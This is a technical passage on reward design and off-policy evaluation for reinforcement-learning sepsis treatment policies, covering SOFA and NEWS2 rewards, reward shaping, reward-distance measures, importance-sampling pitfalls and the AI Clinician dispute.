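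The second reward adds feedback along the way from SOFA, which runs from 0 to 24, and from blood lactate. With κ for the SOFA score and ℓ for lactate in mmol/L, the version that Luo and colleagues give is

$$R_{\text{SOFA}} = -0.025\cdot\mathbf{1}[\kappa_{k+1}=\kappa_k>0] - 0.125\,(\kappa_{k+1}-\kappa_k) - 2\tanh(\ell_{k+1}-\ell_k) + \mathbf{1}[k=T-1]\,(\pm 15)$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is a small penalty for organ failure that does not improve, and the last is +15 for survival or −15 for death. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so lactate can change the reward by at most 2 in a step. But a lactate rise of 1 mmol/L still lowers the reward by about 1.52, as much as a 12-point rise in the SOFA score does.

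The third reward uses NEWS2, the National Early Warning Score 2, which gives points for abnormal breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and consciousness, and for needing extra oxygen. With *N* for the score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1,

$$R_{\text{NEWS2}} = -N_k - \mathbf{1}[k=T-1]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{death}]$$

Every step carries a penalty, death costs one further point, and the best possible total is zero.

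Papers that name the same score may still use different reward formulas. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the first term of the SOFA reward depends on how many organ systems are failing, whether or not the score has changed. The paper's detailed NEWS2 formula replaces the penalty at the last step with −1 or 0, whereas Luo and colleagues add that value to the penalty.

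### Two policies, each best by its own reward

In an invented example, everything about two treatment policies is known exactly. Under policy A, 80% of patients survive, and the average patient has 2 support-free days in the first week, meaning days alive without a vasopressor, ventilator or dialysis. Under policy B, 78% survive, and the average is 4 support-free days. A's developers trained it on survival, and B's developers trained it on support-free days. The clinicians' results fall between those of the two policies.

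| | Survival | Value under the ±100 reward | Support-free days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 79% | 58 | 3 |
| Policy A | 80% | 60 | 2 |
| Policy B | 78% | 56 | 4 |

Policy A scores higher than policy B on survival, 60 to 56, but lower on support-free days, 2 to 4. Each team could truthfully report that its policy beats the clinicians, though each policy does worse than the clinicians on the other team's measure. The table contains no estimation error, so a randomised trial with a million patients in each arm would reproduce it.

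The choice between A and B depends on how much a support-free day is worth relative to survival. If each support-free day earns *c* points on top of the ±100 for survival, A scores 60 + 2*c* and B scores 56 + 4*c*, so B scores higher when *c* is greater than 2. A death avoided is worth 200 points on this scale. Choosing B therefore means accepting one more death for every 100 support-free days gained. Some patients and doctors might accept that and many would not, but hospital records can't be used to determine which of them is right.

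Better-designed rewards would not, in general, avoid such conflicts. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring differences between rewards, cites an earlier proof that two rewards will put some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof does not show that these would be policies anyone would consider using.

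### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Some changes to the reward don't affect how policies rank. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number. Adding the same amount once per stay, without discounting, raises every policy's value by that amount. For example, replacing rewards of ±100 with 100 and 0 is the same as adding 100 at the end of each stay and then halving, so policy values of 60 and 56 become 80 and 78.

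With discounting, that last equivalence fails, because an amount added at the end is worth less the later the end comes. Suppose that survivors leave after ten steps and γ is 0.95. Under policy C, 80% survive and the rest die at step 2. Under policy D, 78% survive and the rest die at step 20. If the reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death, C scores 50.4 and D scores 49.2. If the reward for death is −100 instead, D scores 41 and C scores 31, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a late death. Choosing between these two apparently equivalent codings therefore means making a clinical judgement about how much credit a policy should get for postponing a death.

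A less obvious harmless change is potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ of the patient's state, called a potential, and add to each step's reward

$$F(s_k,s_{k+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the best policy unchanged. As *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes, they also saw that the argument extends to arbitrary policies. The proof is short. Over a whole stay, the added terms sum to

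$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{k}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\right] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every state between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs. If the potential is zero wherever a stay ends, only −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) remains. That depends on the patient's condition on arrival, before the policy has chosen anything, so every policy's value moves by the same amount.

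The requirement that the last state have zero potential is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with two possible endings, worth 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10 respectively, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worse ending gets the higher reward for any γ above about 0.1. Setting both potentials to zero removes the problem.

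*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a more general test that is also easier to apply. An added reward term preserves the ranking of policies, whatever the original reward was, if and only if every policy would have the same value with that term as the only reward.

The SOFA reward does not pass, because its SOFA-change term resembles shaping but does not set the last score to zero. Without discounting, the term sums to −0.125 times the difference between the last score and the first, so a policy that sends patients home with lower SOFA scores gains from it. The effect is modest. A final score 4 points lower adds 0.5 to the reward, which equals a gain in survival of 1.7 percentage points on a scale where life and death are 30 apart.

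Lactate is more troublesome because tanh flattens large changes. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 4 mmol/L in one step, then returns to its starting level by falling 1 mmol/L in each of the next four. The jump lowers the score by 2.0 and each fall adds 1.52, for a net gain of 4.1, equivalent to almost 14 percentage points of survival. Grześ describes a similar problem in early uses of reward shaping, where an algorithm that got a bonus for entering some region and no penalty for leaving learned to return repeatedly. A sepsis policy probably couldn't control lactate that precisely, but the formula still scores a sudden deterioration followed by a slow recovery higher than no deterioration at all.

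A researcher who only wants to help the algorithm learn could use the SOFA score as a true shaping potential, with its value set to zero at the end. The ranking of policies would then depend on survival alone. A researcher who thinks organ failure is bad in itself needs a reward term that changes the ranking, which this kind of shaping does not do.

### A penalty at every step

Adding a constant to every step also fails the test in *Calculus on MDPs* unless all stays have the same length. The constant adds up to more for a policy with longer stays, and treatment affects how long patients stay.

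Under the NEWS2 reward, a patient who dies can score higher than one who recovers. Without discounting, a patient who has a penalty of 0.8 at each of two steps and then dies scores −0.8 − 0.8 − 1 = −2.6. A patient who has a penalty of 0.4 at each of ten steps and survives scores −4, which is worse than the score of the patient who died after eight hours. At 0.4 a step, any survivor who stays for seven steps or more scores below −2.6. The order stays the same with the discount factor of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues use (−2.58 against −3.82) and with Tan and colleagues' version of the reward (−1.8 against −3.6). Adding 1 to the reward at every step reverses the order, giving −0.6 for the patient who died and +6 for the survivor.

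The same thing can happen to whole policies. If every patient follows one of these two courses, a policy under which 80% survive has a value of −3.72, and one under which 90% survive has a value of −3.86. So the reward alone, without an error in either estimate, could explain why a policy in *Smart Imitator* had a much lower value than the clinicians' policy and also a lower estimated mortality.

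How often this happens in practice depends on when patients die. Among the MIMIC-IV patients whom Tan and colleagues studied, those who died had spent a median of 97 hours in intensive care, against 58 for survivors. Patients who die have therefore usually collected more penalties, so the reward mostly scores them below survivors. A learned policy might change that pattern, though, and its developers could not rely on the reward to reveal an increase in early deaths. One repair is to keep applying penalties after death. If each remaining step of a 72-hour window carried the maximum penalty of 1, the early death would score −18.6 instead of −2.6.

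### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A measure of how far apart two rewards are would help distinguish differences in form from differences in substance. Subtracting one formula from the other does not work, because rewards that are numerically far apart can rank every policy identically, as the ±100 reward and the same reward divided by 100 do. A tiny reward and its negative are numerically close, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

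Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition under which two rewards rank all policies the same way in a decision process with finitely many states and treatments. It must be possible to turn one reward into the other by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible next states without changing the expected reward for each state and treatment. If there were no discounting, an example would be replacing a reward of +100 or −100, given when the patient's outcome becomes known, with its expected value, given one step earlier, as soon as the doctor has chosen the last treatment.

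The first widely used distance was EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. It removes the effect of shaping by transforming each reward into

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right]$$

where *s*, *a* and *s*′ are a state, a treatment and the next state, and capital letters stand for states and treatments drawn at random. Any potential hidden in *R* cancels out. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two transformed rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is

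$$\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, 0.5 for a correlation of 0.5, and 1 for opposites.

EPIC draws the next state without regard to the present one. In intensive care, it would evaluate the reward for impossible transitions, such as a patient's SOFA score dropping from 20 to 0 in four hours. A reward written as a formula gives a sensible value for this case, but one that a neural network has learned from data may not, since the network never saw such a transition. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) showed in two physics simulations that impossible transitions can make EPIC useless for learned rewards. The paper's own measure, DARD, draws next states from a model of how the environment behaves.

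STARC, the family of measures that Skalse and colleagues propose, comes with stronger guarantees. The distance *d* is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. It also limits how much harm the wrong reward can do. If policy π<sub>2</sub> scores at least as well as π<sub>1</sub> under *R*<sub>2</sub>, then under *R*<sub>1</sub>

$$V_{R_1}^{\pi_1}-V_{R_1}^{\pi_2}\;\le\; U\cdot\left(\max_\pi V_{R_1}^{\pi}-\min_\pi V_{R_1}^{\pi}\right)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

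Here *V* is a policy's value under the reward in the subscript, and *U* is a constant that does not depend on the rewards or the policies. In their main experiment, they generated 49,152 pairs of rewards for small random decision problems and checked how well each measure of the distance between two rewards tracked the loss from optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC measure.

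One way to compute a STARC distance between two rewards uses a reference policy, such as the clinicians' usual care. For each reward, state and treatment, it calculates the advantage over usual care, which is how much the expected return would change if the patient received that treatment now and usual care afterwards, instead of usual care throughout. The two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when one reward's advantages are a positive multiple of the other's.

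For sepsis, however, this brings back the problem of support. Skalse and colleagues argue that their measure is practical because reinforcement learning researchers can always sample what happens after an action, but they can do this only in a setting such as a simulator, not with a fixed set of records. The estimates are also subject to sampling error. In a simulated robot arm, two rewards that differed only by shaping had an estimated distance of 0.90 when the true distance was 0, while opposite rewards had an estimated distance of 1.71. The estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but the 0.90 alone would not have shown that the first pair was equivalent.

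### Scoring every policy by one reward

Tan and colleagues call direct comparisons between policies trained on different rewards "ill-posed" and use another method, because off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value under a fixed reward. Whether they are right depends on the reward used to score the policies.

If each policy is scored by its own training reward, the objection is correct. In the constructed case, A would get 60 and B would get 4. Dividing the survival reward by 100 does not change how it ranks policies, but A then gets 0.6 and B appears to win. The comparison is meaningless because its result depends on the units. Measuring each policy's improvement over the clinicians does not solve this, since both policies improve on the clinicians by their own measure. Dividing each score by the best achievable score does not solve it either, because that shows how well each training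 run met its target but not which target was better.

Researchers don't have to score a policy by the reward they trained it on. A trained policy is a rule for choosing treatments, and its value can be defined under any reward. Researchers can therefore choose one evaluation reward and estimate every policy's value under it, which puts the estimates on the same scale. This comparison is well defined, but it may still be inaccurate for all the reasons that apply to any off-policy estimate.

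*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) scores policies on MIMIC-IV data under eleven weightings of two goals, avoiding death and shortening the stay. Behaviour cloning, which imitates clinicians, and DDQN, a standard deep learning method, are among three policies that do not change with the weighting. Under fitted Q evaluation, behaviour cloning scores higher than DDQN when only length of stay counts (0.601 to 0.567), but DDQN scores higher when only mortality counts (0.574 to 0.529). Value is linear in the reward, so each policy's score changes linearly with the weighting, and the two scores are equal when mortality has about 43% of the weight.

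Weighted importance sampling also shows a reversal, but at a mortality weight between 20% and 30%, so at a weight of 35% the estimators rank different policies first. When the reward counts only mortality, its estimate for imitation is 0.045, with a confidence interval 0.824 wide. The ranking would depend on the reward even with perfect estimates, but these data do not reliably show where the order changes.

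Someone still has to choose the common reward, and the choice can decide which policy scores higher. Scoring A and B by survival favours A, which was trained on survival, and scoring them by support-free days favours B, which was trained on those. A third measure that neither was trained on, such as whether patients return home, removes the most direct advantage but is not neutral, because it will usually be closer to one training reward than to the other. Reporting every policy's value under several rewards is more informative. If one policy is ahead on all of them, it is also ahead on any positively weighted sum of them, so nobody has to agree on the weights. If each policy is ahead on some, the results at least show what choosing one over the other would give up.

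Wulfe and colleagues point out that off-policy evaluation assesses a training reward only indirectly, through the policy that an algorithm learned from it. Even in a fair comparison, a policy trained on NEWS2 may score worse on survival either because the reward is at fault or because the algorithm failed to optimise it. Using the same algorithm for every reward helps, but some rewards are harder to learn from than others.

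Scoring a policy under another reward takes little extra computation with importance sampling. The weights are ratios of treatment probabilities and do not involve the reward, so researchers can calculate them once and reuse them for each reward. The effective sample size of the whole-trajectory weights is therefore the same under every reward. A policy's value can still be easier to estimate under some rewards than others, since per-decision importance sampling helps only when some of the reward arrives before the end of the stay. Fitted Q evaluation predicts a particular return, so it needs a new regression for each reward, although researchers can combine the results for several rewards to get the result for their weighted sum. A doubly robust estimate can reuse the weights but also needs the new regression.

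A change of reward that preserves the true ranking of policies can still alter the estimated ranking when few patients determine the estimate. Shaping lowers each patient's return by Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), and weighted importance sampling averages that shift over the patients whose treatment matched the policy. Suppose the potential is −0.125 times the SOFA score, and the patients whose treatment matched policy A arrived with an average score of 6, while those who matched policy B arrived with an average of 10. B's estimate then rises by 0.5 relative to A's. Under the ±15 reward, that is equivalent to 1.7 percentage points of survival, though the true gap between the policies is unchanged. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting the shaping terms before they evaluate.

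## Tests on intensive care records using treatment policies known to be poor

Nobody knows the true value of a learned sepsis policy, so researchers cannot check an estimate of it directly. But they can run the same estimator on policies that any intensive care doctor would reject. They usually use one policy that never gives fluid or vasopressors and another that picks among the 25 treatment combinations at random. At each step, the random policy has a one in five chance of giving no vasopressor to a patient in shock, and the same chance of giving the highest dose to a stable patient. If an estimator gives either policy a higher value than the clinicians' policy, then a high estimate for a learned policy is little evidence that it is better than the clinicians'.

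How much a favourable result tells a researcher depends on how often the estimator also scores worse policies above the clinicians'. Suppose it gives a higher score than the clinicians' to 90% of the policies that are better. If it does the same for only 10% of the worse policies, a favourable result multiplies the odds that a policy is better by nine. If it does so for 80% of them, the odds are multiplied by only 1.125, and the result is almost uninformative. Failing a test on policies known to be poor is stronger evidence against an estimator than passing is in its favour, because an estimator that can detect a disastrous policy may still miss a difference of two percentage points in survival.

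### Four policies, two estimators, two answers

Gottesman and colleagues ran this test on their 19,275 MIMIC-III patients, with 750 clusters as the states and a reward of +100 or −100 for survival or death within 90 days. In each of 50 random splits, they learned a policy from 80% of the patients and scored it on the remaining 3,855. They scored each policy with four estimators that use importance weights (per-decision importance sampling, the doubly robust estimator, and a weighted version of each) and with a model of patient dynamics fitted to the training patients.

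Every policy's true value must lie between −100 and 100, but the two unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside that range. The model-based estimates varied much less from split to split, but they were far too high. They reached about 70, which by the researchers' rough formula would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall from 13 steps to about seven. The weighted estimators gave more realistic values, so the researchers used them to compare the learned policy with the clinicians, random dosing and never treating.

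The learned policy looked promising under the weighted doubly robust estimator. Its scores stayed fairly close together and mostly above the clinicians' average, while scores for random dosing and never treating ranged widely and often fell well below that average. But the median scores of all four policies, including the clinicians', were close.

The weighted per-decision estimator, which uses no model, gave different results for the same patients. The scores were more spread out, the learned policy's apparent lead disappeared, and never treating scored highest. The researchers point out that a doubly robust estimate carries over the upward bias of the model it starts from, and this bias is the most likely source of the lead.

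### How never treating comes out best

Never treating is a deterministic policy, so importance sampling keeps only the patients who received no fluid and no vasopressor at any step. Doctors left those patients untreated because they were not very ill, and most of them survived. Gottesman and colleagues call this a selection bias. In principle the weights should correct it, because a severely ill patient who happened to go untreated would get a large weight. An invented example with a single decision shows when the correction works and when it fails.

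| | Mildly ill | Severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 |
| Left untreated by clinicians | 400 | 2 |
| Mortality if treated | 5% | 40% |
| Mortality if untreated | 5% | 90% |

About 12% of patients die under the clinicians' care, and 22% would die if nobody received treatment. Each untreated mild patient gets a weight of 2, and each untreated severe patient gets a weight of 100. If both untreated severe patients die, the most likely result, the estimated mortality of never treating is 24%. If one of them survives, it is 14%. The estimate is crude, but it is right on average and will usually rank never treating as worse than the clinicians' care.

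Now suppose that the clinicians had treated those two patients as well. The calculation then includes no severe patients, so the estimate drops to 5%, and never treating appears to prevent more than half of all deaths. This error is a failure of support. Confounding can produce a similar one. If the two patients stay in the data but the state does not distinguish mild from severe illness, all 402 untreated patients get the same weight, and estimated mortality is again about 5%.

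The first case is almost inevitable over a whole stay. If clinicians leave severely ill patients untreated in 1% of steps, independently each time, they will leave one in a million untreated for three steps in a row.

The same selection can affect a learned policy that recommends plenty of treatment. The 25 test patients who had any weight under the learned policy of Gottesman and colleagues stayed an average of 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, against the usual 13 steps. With a discount of 0.95 a step, the shorter stays alone raise the estimate. At the cohort's mortality of 21%, a group with 3.7-step stays would have an average return of about 48, against 30 for the whole cohort. A correct estimate would give the group's few long stays enough weight to offset this, but a group of 25 may contain almost no long stays.

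The researchers also tried the deterministic policy that most resembles current practice, which always gives the treatment that clinicians most often chose in that state. Only 167 of the 3,855 patients had non-zero weight under it, and their stays averaged six steps. Evaluating even a policy that imitates clinicians would therefore leave out about 96% of the patients.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

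The AI Clinician is the best-known sepsis policy, and its evaluation included both of the poor policies. To build it, Komorowski and colleagues sorted four-hour summaries of MIMIC-III patients into 750 states and counted how often each of 25 treatments led from one state to another. They then applied policy iteration, which calculates the value of the current policy in the resulting model, switches each state to the treatment with the highest value, and repeats until no switch helps. They repeated the whole process 500 times and chose among the resulting policies by scoring each with weighted importance sampling.

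Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of the treatments chosen by their sepsis policy, the AI Clinician, was "on average reliably higher" than that of the clinicians' treatments. They also reported that in a second, much larger group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the policy's. This second finding is weak evidence that the policy is better, because Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for random dosing and for no treatment.

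Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out, in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the original article's 500 runs. They took this as a sign that the model or the evaluation was at fault. They attributed the result to importance sampling. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the clinicians' score, but it has almost no effect on the learned policy's score if that policy would have treated the patient differently. A policy can therefore score higher by disagreeing with the clinicians about patients who are likely to die.

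Jeter and colleagues are right about the scoring, but they also suggest that the algorithm learned to exploit it during training, which does not fit the method they describe. Policy iteration used the counted transitions, and the researchers used importance weights only to score the finished policies. The bias could still have entered during scoring, because the highest of 500 noisy scores tends to be too high, and losing the hard cases is one way to inflate a score.

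Their own replication adds less evidence. It used one-hour steps and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. This excluded everyone whose records could have been used to estimate the no-drug policy's performance, so the replication could not test the result that had prompted it. They also showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for hours while their version of the policy recommended no treatment, but one patient and a different model provide little evidence about the AI Clinician.

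In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers accepted the no-drug result and explained it as Gottesman and colleagues had: weighted importance sampling discards every patient who received a drug, so it scores that policy on only the healthiest patients. They denied that this affected the AI Clinician, for two reasons. First, the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, whereas a policy that owed its score to healthy untreated patients would mostly recommend no drugs. Second, the clinicians' treatment is closer to no drugs than the AI Clinician's is, yet the clinicians scored lowest of the three.

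Neither reason answers the criticism. Policy iteration determined the policy's recommendations before anyone calculated a weight, so a bias in the scoring need not show up in the doses. The comparison with the clinicians fails because the bias depends on which patients drop out of each estimate, and none drop out of the clinicians', which includes even the sickest. To rule out the bias, the developers would have had to show how many patients determined the AI Clinician's score, how ill those patients were and how long they stayed. The reply contains no such figures.

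It does report that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. The developers had also barred the algorithm from choosing treatments that clinicians rarely gave, which guards against the worst kind of extrapolation, where a policy recommends something nobody has tried. But in the other 237 states, almost a third, clinicians had given the recommended treatment no more than 5% of the time. And even if the recommended treatment is fairly common at each step, stays that follow the policy throughout can be very rare. If clinicians gave the recommended treatment in 30% of cases at every step, six times the threshold, fewer than one 13-step stay in five million would match the policy throughout.

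Jeter and colleagues had also asked for evidence that the model fitted the data. In reply, the developers simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy. Mortality was 22.47% in the simulation and 22.5% in the records, and the average stay was 14.51 steps in the simulation and 14.42 in the records. This match is nearly automatic, because the model is a table of transition frequencies counted from the same records. When it is run from the patients' starting states with the clinicians' own treatment frequencies, it must reproduce the average mortality and length of stay in those records, even if its states omit most of what matters about a patient. The match is therefore no evidence that the model can predict what would happen under different treatment.

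On balance, the critics showed that the estimator behind the main claim had failed an elementary test. The developers' reply confirms how the failure arises but does not show that their policy avoided it, so the word "reliably" in their claim is unsupported. But nothing in the exchange shows that the AI Clinician would harm patients or that it is worse than the doctors. The developers wrote that it was nowhere near ready for clinical use and acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is a very difficult problem. They were probably familiar with that difficulty, since three of them also co-wrote the 2018 paper by Gottesman and colleagues and *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019).

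### Withholding treatment from the sickest patients

Never treating anyone is an extreme policy, and its developers would notice. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) describes a subtler policy that treats most patients normally but withholds treatment from those in critical condition. Clinicians almost never withhold treatment from these patients, so their weights fall towards zero. Most of the patients who died were critical at some point, so most of the negative rewards drop out of the estimate, and the policy would get a misleadingly high score.

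They did not test this argument experimentally, but it follows from the formula for the weights. Algorithms also produce such policies in practice, as Gottesman and colleagues found with their own. The errors in learning and scoring are therefore in the same direction, and the estimator may be least able to detect the algorithm's most likely mistake.

Nanayakkara and colleagues note one exception: doctors do withhold treatment from critical patients when the family decides to stop extraordinary measures. This may be common. In their data, clinicians gave vasopressors in only about 40% of the states that preceded a death, and the share dropped rapidly over the last ten hours. Their learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors in such states. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) cites studies in which doctors had withdrawn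 life-sustaining treatment from between 0% and 84% of the intensive care patients who died, and notes that the records have no label for the goal of care.

The few critical patients whose care matched a policy of withholding treatment may be mostly people whom doctors expected to die. If enough of them remain in the calculation, their large weights could lower the policy's score. The estimator would then pass the test for a bad reason, because those deaths are weak evidence of what withholding treatment would do to a patient who could have recovered.

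### Random dosing in a 2026 evaluation

Later methods have not removed the problem. Luo and colleagues found in 2024 that random policies sometimes outscored learned ones, depending on the reward and the evaluation method. In 2026, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* reported a full set of diagnostics with its results, so readers can see why the policies received the scores they did.

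The main policy in that study uses a language model trained to imitate clinicians. At each step, the model generates eight candidate treatments. A separate network discards those for which its own predictions differ too much, then selects the one with the highest predicted value. The developers scored the policy on 500 MIMIC-III patients held out of training. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1, with a discount of 0.99 per step, so true values must lie between −1 and 1. The effective sample sizes are calculated from the weights at the end of the stay using Kish's formula.

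| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q evaluation | Effective sample size, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model of the clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Second network imitating the clinicians | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.5 |
| Random dosing | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |
| Language model without training on clinicians | 0.181 | 0.308 | 2.1 |
| Deep learning policy in the style of the AI Clinician | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
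| Language model with value-guided selection | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |

Both estimators rank random dosing below the clinicians, as expected, but the doubly robust estimate for random dosing is lower than any policy's value can be. Its 95% interval runs from −1.996 to 0.838, and the interval for the difference from the clinicians includes zero. The doubly robust result from these 500 patients therefore does not rule out that random dosing is better than the clinicians.

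The same estimator puts the value-guided policy ahead of the clinicians by 0.214, with an interval from 0.091 to 0.300. This result rests on hardly more evidence than the one for random dosing, although it looks much firmer. One patient has 99% of the final weight under random dosing, and one has two thirds of it under the value-guided policy. The developers calculated the intervals by resampling patients while keeping all the fitted models fixed. If the few patients with large weights had outcomes close to the model's predictions, every resample will give a similar estimate, and the narrow interval will mostly reflect the agreement between the model and those few outcomes.

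The second row of the table is in some ways a better test than random dosing. It evaluates a network with the same design as the model of the clinicians. The developers trained this network separately on the same clinicians' choices, then raised the probabilities of its most likely treatments somewhat. Two imitations of the same doctors should have nearly the same value. Fitted Q evaluation puts them 0.016 apart, but the doubly robust estimator puts them 1.148 apart, more than half of the possible range. This happens because small differences between the two networks' probabilities multiply over the stay until two or three patients dominate the estimate. An estimator that gives such different values to two imitations of the same clinicians is unlikely to measure a modest improvement on their treatment choices.

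Fitted Q evaluation appears steadier, but it disagrees with the doubly robust estimate on two rankings. It ranks the AI Clinician-style policy above the clinicians, while the doubly robust estimate ranks it far below them. It also ranks the untrained language model below random dosing, and the doubly robust estimate reverses that order. Its value of 0.395 for random dosing corresponds to a mortality of about 28%, compared with the 15.2% of test patients who died. We don't know whether that value is correct, and the true mortality under random dosing could be much higher.

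The clinicians' value is the only one researchers can check. A mortality of 15.2% and an average of nearly ten steps imply a value of about 0.64, so fitted Q evaluation underestimates the clinicians' value by about 0.07. That is more than half of the 0.118 advantage it estimates for the value-guided policy. The error may be similar for both policies and so cancel out in the comparison, but the data do not guarantee this.

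The value-guided policy is the only one in the table that both estimators rate above the clinicians. The developers treat such agreement as better evidence than either estimate alone, because one estimator fails through unstable weights and the other through extrapolation. This reasoning has some merit, but the doubly robust estimate starts from the fitted Q predictions. When almost no patients contribute to the correction, the two estimates are far from independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

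Adding patients would help less than expected. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, had 44,894 patients but an effective sample size of only 93.6 by the same formula.

Random dosing is also an easy test for methods that rely on a model or a regression. It picks treatments without using the predictions, so it benefits from the model's overestimates only by chance. A learned policy picks the treatments with the highest predicted values, including those that the model overestimates. A model can therefore produce a plausible estimate for random dosing and still greatly overestimate the value of the learned policy, as happened with the model-based estimates of Gottesman and colleagues.

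### Keeping policies close to clinical practice

The usual remedy is to evaluate only policies that resemble what clinicians already do. Gottesman and colleagues recommend both this and using policies that choose among several treatments with different probabilities instead of always selecting one. They argue that identifying which of the treatments doctors gave worked best is a more realistic aim than finding, in old records, an excellent treatment that no doctor tried.

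One way to stay close is to mix the new policy with the clinicians' behaviour:

$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid s)=(1-\lambda)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)+\lambda\,\pi_e(a\mid s)$$

At λ = 0 this is the clinicians' policy, and at λ = 1 it is the new one. For a single decision, the gain shrinks in exact proportion:

$$V^{\pi_\lambda}-V^{\pi_b}=\lambda\left(V^{\pi_e}-V^{\pi_b}\right)$$

Over a whole stay the relation is only approximate, but it is close enough to show the trade-off. The table compares the mixed policy with the clinicians on the same patients, using the earlier example of 1,000 patients with 13-step stays, in which clinicians have a 0.7 chance of giving the recommended treatment at each step. It assumes that about 80% survive, that the full policy would raise survival by two percentage points and, for simplicity, that outcomes are unrelated to the weights.

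| Share of the new policy (λ) | Effective sample size | Gain to detect (points) | Standard error of the gain (points) | Patients needed for the gain to be twice its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 946 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 9,100 |
| 0.25 | 709 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 10,500 |
| 0.5 | 266 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 17,600 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 164,000 |

Staying close to the behavior policy therefore makes the improvement easier to detect, because the standard error falls faster than the gain. At λ = 0.1, the researcher needs about an eighteenth as many patients as for the full policy. Reducing λ below about 0.25 helps little more, since the gain and its standard error then shrink almost in proportion. The effective sample size is misleading on its own. Even when it is 946 out of 1,000, the estimate cannot detect the improvement because the improvement is so small.

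The developers in the language-model study applied this remedy to 571 patients at a second hospital, Peking University Third Hospital, where the policies chose only the vasopressor dose. They mixed every policy with a model of the local clinicians. They set the mixing weight λ so that, at every time step, the effective sample size was at least a tenth of the number of patients used for the check and no patient held more than a tenth of the total weight. The estimates became much steadier, and the width of the doubly robust interval for random dosing fell from 2.8 to 0.16.

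Random dosing also tied with the clinicians, at 0.330 each. The tie may be accurate, because after the mixing the "random" policy consisted partly of the clinicians' own treatment. But that policy is then no longer known to be poor, so the test cannot separate a good estimator from a bad one. The value-guided policy's lead fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The mixing may not explain the whole drop, because the hospital, patients and treatments also differed from those in the first evaluation.

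Other studies keep the policy close to clinicians' decisions by changing how the algorithm learns. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a 2026 thesis, compared three methods. One imitated clinicians, and another performed similarly to it. The three methods' confidence intervals overlapped under both weighted importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation.

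Nanayakkara and colleagues cut the number of treatment combinations from 25 to nine so that the data would contain enough examples of each. They also shortened the time steps from four hours to one, which suits the pace of sepsis treatment but makes whole-stay importance sampling harder. A 52-hour stay then has 52 decisions, and even if clinicians and the policy agreed 90% of the time, only about 0.4% of such stays would match the policy at every decision.

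A policy can also stay within the data and still receive an implausible score. Yan's *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* describes a method that keeps the policy in regions the records cover and adds limits based on medical knowledge. On MIMIC-III, it reduced estimated mortality by 78% compared with the clinicians' decisions. If a fifth of patients die under usual care, adjusting treatments that doctors already give would have to lower that to about 4%. The large trials of fluid strategies in sepsis found differences close to zero. A well-chosen policy might do better than a fixed strategy, but hardly by that much, so the estimate is probably wrong.

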